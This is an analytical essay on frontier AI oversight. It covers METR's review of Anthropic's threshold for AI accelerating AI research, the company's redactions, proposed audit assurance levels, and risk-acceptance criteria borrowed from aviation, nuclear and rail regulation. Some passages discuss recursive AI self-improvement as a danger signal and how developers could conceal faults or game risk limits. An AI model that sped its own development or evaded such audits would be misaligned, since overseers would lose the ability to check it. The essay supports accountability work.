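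*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold works as an early warning, since dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards are ready if progress speeds up enough. However, a speed of progress is not a risk estimate, because it includes neither a harm nor the probability of one.

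METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

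METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The result depends on how one analyses the index.

| Basis of the figure | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
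|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error. The index is also losing precision, because the newest models solve nearly every problem in some of its benchmarks.

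Access to internal models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that newer internal releases raised it to about 1.9. He adds that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

Even a precise figure of 1.9 would not show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.7 by the policy's.

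The second condition, on causes, is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But researchers also use computing power to try out ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster thanks to AI has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a simple model of progress:

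software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute. Progress then doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. For Anthropic, Tadepalli calculates that counting compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to attribute the whole doubling to AI. But Anthropic's policy distinguishes automation from growth in compute, so a reviewer has to decide whether to attribute that growth to AI before applying the policy. The wording is lenient, since it requires only that the attribution to AI be plausible.

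### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark index but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

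Anthropic also withdrew part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an auditor under the Digital Services Act who could not complete part of an audit would have to explain why in the report. The public knows about this change because METR chose to disclose it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

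The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public reports did not give quite the same picture as its private ones on this subject. In August, the company published a 186-page risk report covering its models up to July. According to a commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic graded its risks in words and rated the risk from automated research "low". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR had seen. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

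From data in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was therefore correct if one takes 1.97 as exact and applies the threshold literally. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and no available measurement is nearly that precise. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

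This is probably the episode's best argument for outside review. Readers of the public report could not have known that Anthropic thought the factor of 2 might already have been exceeded. METR knew because it had read both versions, and it was able to publish the difference even though most of the underlying data stayed secret.

METR's review appeared late, on 5 November, almost four months after the July date to which its finding about the models refers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic declared around the same time. In a prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met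 the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because its first condition covers expected as well as observed progress. Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, had already concluded from the public text that the company had crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced the declaration. The decision was up to Anthropic, which had also written the threshold and chosen how to measure it.

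### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

An earlier review by METR shows why it helps to judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 called the catastrophic risk from AI automating research "very low". In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not establish it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic's employees described how they used the company's models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR examined that possibility at the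 company later in the year.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A conformity assessor who had to decide whether the developer's file itself demonstrated a very low risk would have had to fail the file. METR could report both that it accepted the conclusion and that the file did not demonstrate it, which was more useful to readers than a pass or a fail. However, its review did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

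The May review also relied on non-public material, which METR lists in the updated version as internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself. METR notes that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report. The November assessment was more informative in this respect, because METR described what was missing and how much its conclusions depended on it.

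### Four levels of assurance

A reader may be able to conclude much more from one review of a company than from another. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with contributions from more than forty researchers, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly something about the properties of a particular system | Yes; the best of current practice |
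| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Something about the company's full range of systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Access deep enough to expose deliberate concealment | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

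METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews, non-public data and a question about the whole company. But it covered one risk, and Anthropic could withdraw part of the work. With its restricted access, METR probably would not have caught a developer that was determined to mislead it. This limits the assurance level, which has to describe what the auditor could have detected, but it is no reason to suspect Anthropic, which volunteered for the review.

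The levels grade confidence in the audit, not the size of the risk. Suppose an AAL-1 audit supports one developer's estimate that its model will cause $5 million in losses a year, and an AAL-2 audit supports another developer's estimate of $500 million. The second estimate is better supported but a hundred times as large, so a customer who took the higher level as a sign of a safer product would choose the more dangerous model.

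A low level of assurance can make a risk seem larger to an outsider. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the first developer has concealed a fault that would raise the yearly losses to $1 billion. The expected loss is then 0.95 × $5 million + 0.05 × $1 billion, or about $55 million, eleven times the developer's own figure. An AAL-4 audit that ruled out concealment would bring it back to $5 million. For a developer with nothing to hide, a deeper audit could be worth far more than another round of ordinary tests. However, the 5% is invented, and a regulator would find it very hard to justify such a figure for a real company.

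### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost does not seem to be the main problem with outside review. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one risk at one company. If each of the four risks in the EU's code needed the same effort, a full review would take about two person-years, a small expense for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. The expense would be a greater burden on smaller developers, which is one reason to make the lighter AAL-1 the general baseline and ask for AAL-2 only from the leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends automating audit procedures where possible, and using insurance and public procurement to give companies a commercial reason to pay for audits.

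Qualified reviewers are scarcer than funding. Reviewing five companies twice a year at that rate would occupy about 21 full-time specialists, who would need to understand both AI research and the particular risk. At present, the same organisations are involved repeatedly. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no conflict of interest review that person's work, but similar cases seem likely in such a small field.

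The need for secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A company that explains exactly how it sped up its research may help competitors do the same, and if fast progress is the danger, publishing the explanation increases it. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should stay confidential, and treats this as a reason to have auditors, since experts can examine what the public cannot. It proposes publishing a summary and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts that the assessment would not have been available without them. He still thinks the US Congress should subpoena the complete version.

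Giving a regulator the full text would only partly answer the objection. Someone other than METR and Anthropic could then check the reasoning, if the regulator employed people able to follow it, but the public would still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The public already does this with confidential parts of financial audits, but financial auditors work to common standards and can lose their right to practise. Standards for frontier AI auditing are still at an early stage, and developers can influence when a review takes place, what it covers and what the auditor publishes.

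*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but incompetent reviewer. It could also worsen the shortage of auditors, because the few experienced groups would have to qualify first and new ones might struggle to gain experience without accreditation. The proposal includes tiered accreditation, which could reduce this problem by letting newcomers start with simpler audits. If strict rules took effect before enough auditors could meet them, developers in the EU could more often use the code's exception for providers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

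## Acceptance criteria: how much risk is allowed and who decides

An acceptance criterion is the rule that separates an acceptable residual risk from an unacceptable one. Even if an outside auditor confirmed every input to the coding assistant's $96 million estimate, somebody would still have to compare the estimate with a criterion to decide whether the developer could release the assistant. There are four main types of criterion. An absolute limit caps the amount of harm or its probability. A comparison requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one. A duty to reduce risk requires the developer to keep adding safeguards until the next one would be unreasonable or impossible. A prohibition rules out a practice or a design regardless of the probability of harm.

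The type of criterion chosen can determine the result. Each year, the recruitment software in the earlier example wrongly rejects 400 of 10,000 qualified men and 800 of 10,000 qualified women. The table applies one invented criterion of each type to this software.

| Type | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | At most 500 more women than men wrongly rejected a year | Pass: the difference is 400 |
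| Comparison | No worse than the human recruiters, who wrongly rejected 7% of each sex | Pass overall (1,200 against 1,400), fail for women (800 against 700) |
| Duty to reduce risk | The provider must make every improvement that it can reasonably afford | Fail, if a cheap update would bring the rate for women down to 5% |
| Prohibition | The software must not use an applicant's sex | Depends on how the software works, not on its error rate |

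Regulators often combine these types. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five fields they compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Under US aircraft rules, for example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't defend a design by showing that the critical part fails only once in a trillion hours. For some catastrophes that take two failures, the rules combine a duty with a limit. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that the failures that could stay hidden for more than one flight have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000 (text reprinted by CustomsMobile).

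An AI developer would find it much harder to give such a guarantee, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts whose failures can be traced. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known absolute limit, derived in the European guidance *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, allows each kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner at most once per billion flight hours.

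1. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours.
2. Problems with the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, and it seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse. All system failures together may therefore cause one serious accident per ten million hours.
3. Nobody can check that total before analysing every system on the aircraft together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and each gets a hundredth of the total.

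10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate and the 10% came from experience, but the 100 was a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each only just met its target, the total risk would be three times what the regulators intended. Accepting the historical rate as a benchmark was a value judgement.

Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes this as a principle of proportionality. The definitions of the two most severe classes below follow the training firm Sassofia (2024).

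| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 |

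FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current American guidance, averages the probability of a failure condition over a whole fleet. It divides the expected number of times the condition will occur in the lives of all aircraft of a type by the total hours they will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition that just meets the catastrophic target has about a 9% chance of occurring, and 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents.

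The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers to measure risk per hour rather than per flight because exposure time relates best to people's lives. A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million hours roughly matches the ordinary risk of dying. The Federation also reports that the EU's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis over cities. The assumption of 100 failure conditions applied to large aircraft, so the same target may imply a different total risk for an air taxi.

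Aviation regulators don't apply the billion-hour target to everything. The FAA exempts emergency exits and other evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to determine a probability, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also distinguishes failures from errors, such as a mistake in a requirement or design. Manufacturers address errors through "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting them. A wrong answer from an AI model resembles a design error more than a failure such as a worn-out pump, so aviation practice gives little support for applying the target to it directly.

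### Nuclear goals and the British limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its 1986 safety goals in proportion to the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million a year.

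The commissioners, whom the president appoints, adopted the goals seven years after the Three Mile Island accident, following public comment and a trial period. They had good data on ordinary deaths, but the 0.1% was their own judgement of what counted as a small addition. Because the goals apply to the risk per person, a plant with 100,000 neighbours could cause ten times as many expected deaths as a plant with 10,000 and still meet them. The goals also don't limit how much land an accident may make uninhabitable.

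Because deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate, the Commission later endorsed a simpler benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. This resembles AI developers' capability tiers, which also measure something that comes before the harm. Unlike the developers, though, the Commission had already stated how much harm it would accept.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combined limits on risk with a duty to reduce it. HSE published this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B plant recommended it, and extended it to other industries in 2001. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for nearly all workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for the public. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, employers must make the risk as low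 as reasonably practicable. The limit for workers was close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations, and the limit for the public was close to the risk of dying on the roads at the time.

"Reasonably practicable" means that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death a year. Over 25 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, and a guard that halves the risk would prevent 0.25 of a death. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard's benefit is £500,000. The employer would probably have to buy the guard if it cost £600,000, but not if it cost £20 million.

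Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued for a test of reasonableness for AI, which would weigh costs against benefits openly. The Commission's draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable if read narrowly. Their argument still matters because the final Act requires reduction as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost. The weakness of a reasonableness test is that the provider usually knows most about the cost of a safeguard and has an interest in exaggerating it.

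The HSE also said that an industrial site's risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of victims to define a catastrophic risk but sets no maximum probability. A 2% yearly chance of killing 50 people would be 100 times the HSE limit, and a 0.002% chance would be a tenth of it.

### Three ways to accept a risk on the railway

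The EU's rail method, in Regulation 402/2013, lets a company show in different ways that a risk is acceptable. It applies to significant changes to the railway, and the company proposing the change carries out the assessment. The company lists the hazards, sets aside those that are broadly acceptable, and chooses one of three principles for each of the others:

- **Codes of practice:** the company follows a recognised standard that controls the hazard.
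- **A reference system:** it shows that the new system is at least as safe as a similar one with a good safety record.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** it estimates the risk and compares it with a criterion.

Suppose a company adds an AI camera to a train to detect obstacles on the track. It could use an existing standard for the power supply and a comparison with an older train for the brake controls. The obstacle detection is new, so the company would probably have to estimate its risk. The method therefore requires numbers mainly where there is too little experience to rely on, which is also where good data are scarce.

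The regulation, as amended in 2015, sets numerical design targets for technical systems. A failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths may occur at most once per billion operating hours, the same figure as in aviation. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is once per ten million hours. For a fleet of 500 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year, the first target allows at most one failure every 500 years and the second at most one every five years. The European Commission set common targets so that each country would accept assessments from the others. As in aviation, companies control systematic errors through safety and quality processes as well as the targets.

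An independent assessment body checks whether the company has applied the method correctly and whether the results are suitable. But the company makes the final declaration that it has controlled the risks. It may disagree with the assessment body if it justifies and documents the disagreement.

### What to count for an AI system

Aviation and rail set risk limits per hour of operation, while the nuclear goals and the main British limits use the yearly risk to a person. Neither unit is an obvious choice for an AI system with many uses. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the probability of harm can look low or high depending on whether it is measured per interaction or over a whole year.

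A hypothetical health chatbot has 5 million users, who each have 200 six-minute conversations with it a year. One conversation in 10 million leads to a death.

| Unit | Risk | Compared with existing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 10 million | No obvious counterpart |
| One hour of use | 1 in 1 million | The same as aviation's historical rate of serious accidents, though one air accident can kill hundreds |
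| One user for a year | 1 in 50,000 | Five times below the British limit for the public, twenty times above "broadly acceptable" |
| All users for a year | 100 deaths | No counterpart in the individual limits |

If the number of users doubles, the deaths double too, but the other three figures stay the same. A regulator that limited only the risk per conversation would not notice the increase in deaths. Small harms can also add up for one person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly.

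Averages over all users can also mislead. If all 100 deaths occur among the 1% of users who ask about serious symptoms, those 50,000 people face a yearly risk of 1 in 500, twenty times the British limit for the public. The American nuclear goals avoid this problem because they apply only to people who live near a plant. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be a separate limit for each risky use, but the developer would first have to find out what people use it for.

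The coding assistant needs another unit because most of its victims are not its users. A yearly limit on losses seems natural, but regulators would have to divide it among products, as aviation divided its limit on risk among failure conditions. Suppose a government tolerates $1 billion a year in additional cybercrime from AI. If it divides this equally among ten models, each may add $100 million, and the assistant passes with its $56 million. With twenty models, the limit is $50 million each and the assistant fails, although nothing about it has changed.

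Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. Requiring estimates in more than one unit of risk also seems right. The HSE already uses one limit for individuals and another for large accidents, and a regulator of chatbots could limit both the risk to the most exposed users and the total number of deaths.

### Limits set by developers or by regulators

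A developer that chooses both the limit and the unit can choose a test it will pass. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". For example, a provider could assign zero probability to any harm it has never observed and then collect very little data, which would bring its estimated risk to zero.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks and found that many used words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Most treated a capability level as a yes-or-no boundary instead of estimating the probability of harm. Frameworks often compared a new model with earlier AI models, not with a world without AI, which allows risk to rise gradually. If each of ten successive models raises losses by 10% and nobody considers 10% significant, losses end up 2.6 times as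 high.

Some developers have set numerical thresholds. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which cannot relax a certification rule, a developer can change its own threshold without anyone else's approval.

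The main argument for leaving the limits to developers is that regulators know too little to set them. Developers are the first to see what a new model can do, and a legal threshold tied to a benchmark may be useless within months. Even specialists don't agree on how to model the risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on the state of the art.

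This argument is strong for capability tests but weaker for limits on harm. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to decide how many deaths or how much financial damage is tolerable, and such a limit doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does. Touzet and colleagues describe one possible division of labour, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those models, and regulators would compare the results with limits fixed beforehand. The developer could still translate the limit into a capability test for daily use, much as the nuclear regulator uses core damage.

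The translation would be the weak point. Human experts and a language model differed by more than a factor of ten on how much AI adds to the risk in one ransomware scenario, so an AI system could meet a limit on one set of estimates and exceed it on the other. Aviation regulators could start from a long record of accidents, which AI regulators lack. The lack of such a record is a good reason to treat early limits as provisional, but not to let the developer choose them.

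Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that decisions about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, including detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. The Sizewell inquiry shows that a public process can lead to numerical limits, but it concerned one power station in a known place, and the people affected by a general-purpose model are much harder to identify and consult.

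### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to turn vague thresholds into measurable ones. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which influence which. Each node has a set of possible states and a table giving the probability of each state for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the rest.

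Suppose a regulator wants to restrict a model if the probability that it adds more than $1 billion a year to phishing losses exceeds 10%. In a very small invented network, one node is whether the model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. Before testing, analysts think there is a 30% chance that it does. Losses would then pass $1 billion with a probability of 20%, compared with 5% otherwise:

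0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

The model is just below the threshold. In a test, its messages then fool a group of security professionals. The analysts think this result had an 80% chance of occurring if the model writes at expert level and a 20% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it writes at expert level rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and the probability of passing $1 billion rises to 14.5%. The regulator would now restrict the model. If better email filters then halved the probability of large losses in both cases, the figure would fall to 7.2%, and the regulator could lift the restriction. A capability threshold would have missed that change, because the model's ability stayed the same.

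Networks can also combine expert opinion with data. Analysts can count an expert's estimate as a certain number of observations, depending on how confident the expert is. If an expert's estimate of 30% counts as 20 tests, and 10 of 20 real tests succeed, the combined estimate is (6 + 10) out of 40, or 40%. Ecologists use such methods in risk assessments.

SaferAI's scenarios follow an attack stage by stage, while the networks focus on how parts of the wider system, including its defences, affect one another. This makes the networks better suited to monitoring whether a threshold is near. However, standard networks cannot contain loops, so they do not easily represent attackers who respond to better filters and defenders who respond in turn. The tables also grow quickly. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, few of which would have any supporting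 data.

The network also does not produce the 10% or the $1 billion. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. Their method could help a regulator apply a threshold consistently once somebody has chosen it. If nobody has, a developer could build an excellent network and then select a threshold just above the result.

### Wrongful refusals and fundamental rights

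The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, where many people reject the idea of an acceptable rate of violations. For example, a welfare office might use software to decide on applications from 100,000 eligible people a year. If the software wrongly refuses 1% of them, and the officials it replaced wrongly refused 3%, then 2,000 fewer people a year lose money they are entitled to.

The other 1,000 gain nothing from that improvement. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that science can explain what causes discrimination but cannot determine how much interference with a right is acceptable, which is a normative and political decision. On this view, some remaining effects are intolerable because they could leave a person below the minimum that human dignity requires. A wrongful refusal that leaves someone without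 food might be an example.

But the officials also made wrongful refusals, so a rule allowing none would have excluded them too. Gasiola and colleagues argue that quantification is compatible with protecting rights. EU courts already judge how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and one court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred. For rights that money is unsuitable for measuring, such as freedom of expression, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences by severity.

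They also read the AI Act as putting severity first. The Act prohibits some practices regardless of probability, whereas a calculation of expected harm alone could rate a grave but very unlikely interference as low risk. For example, the Act bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, however accurate the software is. This prohibition has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so a system's purpose can matter as well as the severity of the harm.

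A rate of wrongful refusals can therefore be part of an acceptance criterion. A high rate is good evidence that the system is unacceptable, but a low rate does not establish that it respects people's rights. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals fall on an ethnic minority with 9,000 eligible applicants. The overall error rate is still 1%, but members of the minority face a rate of 10%, compared with about 0.1% for everyone else. Whether a person can appeal and get the money within a week also matters. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, go further and argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on the context and are for a court to decide.

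European standards for AI have to cover fundamental rights. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no other EU product standards of this type do, and this is a new challenge for assessors. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, users and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to these rights systematically.

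Annex C of CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228 deals with the problem in two parts, one on how the protection of fundamental rights varies and the other on acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. An interference is not always a violation. EU law allows proportionate limits on many rights for a good reason, but it allows no justification for torture. The annex's guidance on acceptability criteria implies that some interferences can be acceptable.

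The draft standard specifies no acceptable levels of risk, so it does not set a permissible rate of wrongful refusals. The welfare software's provider would have to justify the 1% itself, and an authority or a court could later disagree. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, expected this kind of gap, concluding that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions and that civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers to helping write the standards. The German standards institute DIN scheduled public comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft for 11 September to 11 November 2026. The committee can change the annex while the text remains a draft, but setting a precise limit would also require changing the standard's scope.

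## Uncertainty: when a measured number shows that a limit is met

An estimate of $96 million is below a limit of $100 million, but if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the true value may be above the limit. Testing laboratories routinely face a milder form of this problem, because no scale or thermometer is exact. They handle it with a decision rule, which states in advance how to account for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit.

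Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that reports a pass or fail must define its decision rule and agree on it with the customer, unless the specification already contains one. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, calls for this agreement before measurement begins, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

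### Passing a bad item and failing a good one

The main reference on the subject is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. It distinguishes false acceptance, which is passing an item that breaks the limit, from false rejection, which is failing an item that meets it. The buyer or user often bears the consequences of a false acceptance, while a false rejection makes the producer lose a good product. For a given measurement, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common.

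Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. If the value is exactly on the limit and errors in both directions are equally likely, the decision has a 50% chance of being wrong. Laboratories therefore usually combine this rule with a cap on uncertainty. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, calls a decision worthless if it ignores uncertainty entirely. In an example from its guidance *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a vehicle with a weight limit of 2,200 kg passes only if the scale shows less than that and the 95% uncertainty is at most 100 kg.

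A guard band is a safety margin between the limit and the highest measured value that passes. If the margin were the full 100 kg, the vehicle would pass only if its measured weight were 2,100 kg or less. If the margin is two standard deviations and the measurement errors follow a bell curve, at most 2.3% of decisions to pass an item measured at the highest passing value would be wrong.

The margin can also lie above the limit. OIML gives the example of police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads at least 107 km/h. This guard band gives the driver the benefit of the doubt, while a margin below the weight limit gives it to other road users. OIML treats the choice of who gets the benefit of the doubt as a business or policy decision that measurement experts cannot make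 alone.

### The $96 million estimate against a limit of $100 million

The developer of the hypothetical coding assistant expects losses of $96 million a year, with a range from $32 million to $288 million. Under simple acceptance, which compares only the central estimate with the limit, the assistant passes an assumed limit of $100 million. It fails if the whole range must fall within the limit, because the top of the range is almost three times the limit.

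If the range is a 95% interval and the logarithm of the losses follows a bell curve, the true figure has a 47% chance of exceeding $100 million. A pass under simple acceptance would therefore be almost as likely to be wrong as right. A guard band would have to be as wide as the uncertainty, a factor of three. ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes, which would work as follows for estimates this uncertain.

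| Central estimate | Outcome | Chance that the true figure exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $33 million | Pass | At most 2.5% |
| $33 million to $100 million | Conditional pass | 2.5% to 50% |
| $100 million to $300 million | Conditional fail | 50% to 97.5% |
| Over $300 million | Fail | Over 97.5% |

The assistant gets a conditional pass. This describes the evidence better than a plain pass, but somebody still has to decide whether the developer may release the product.

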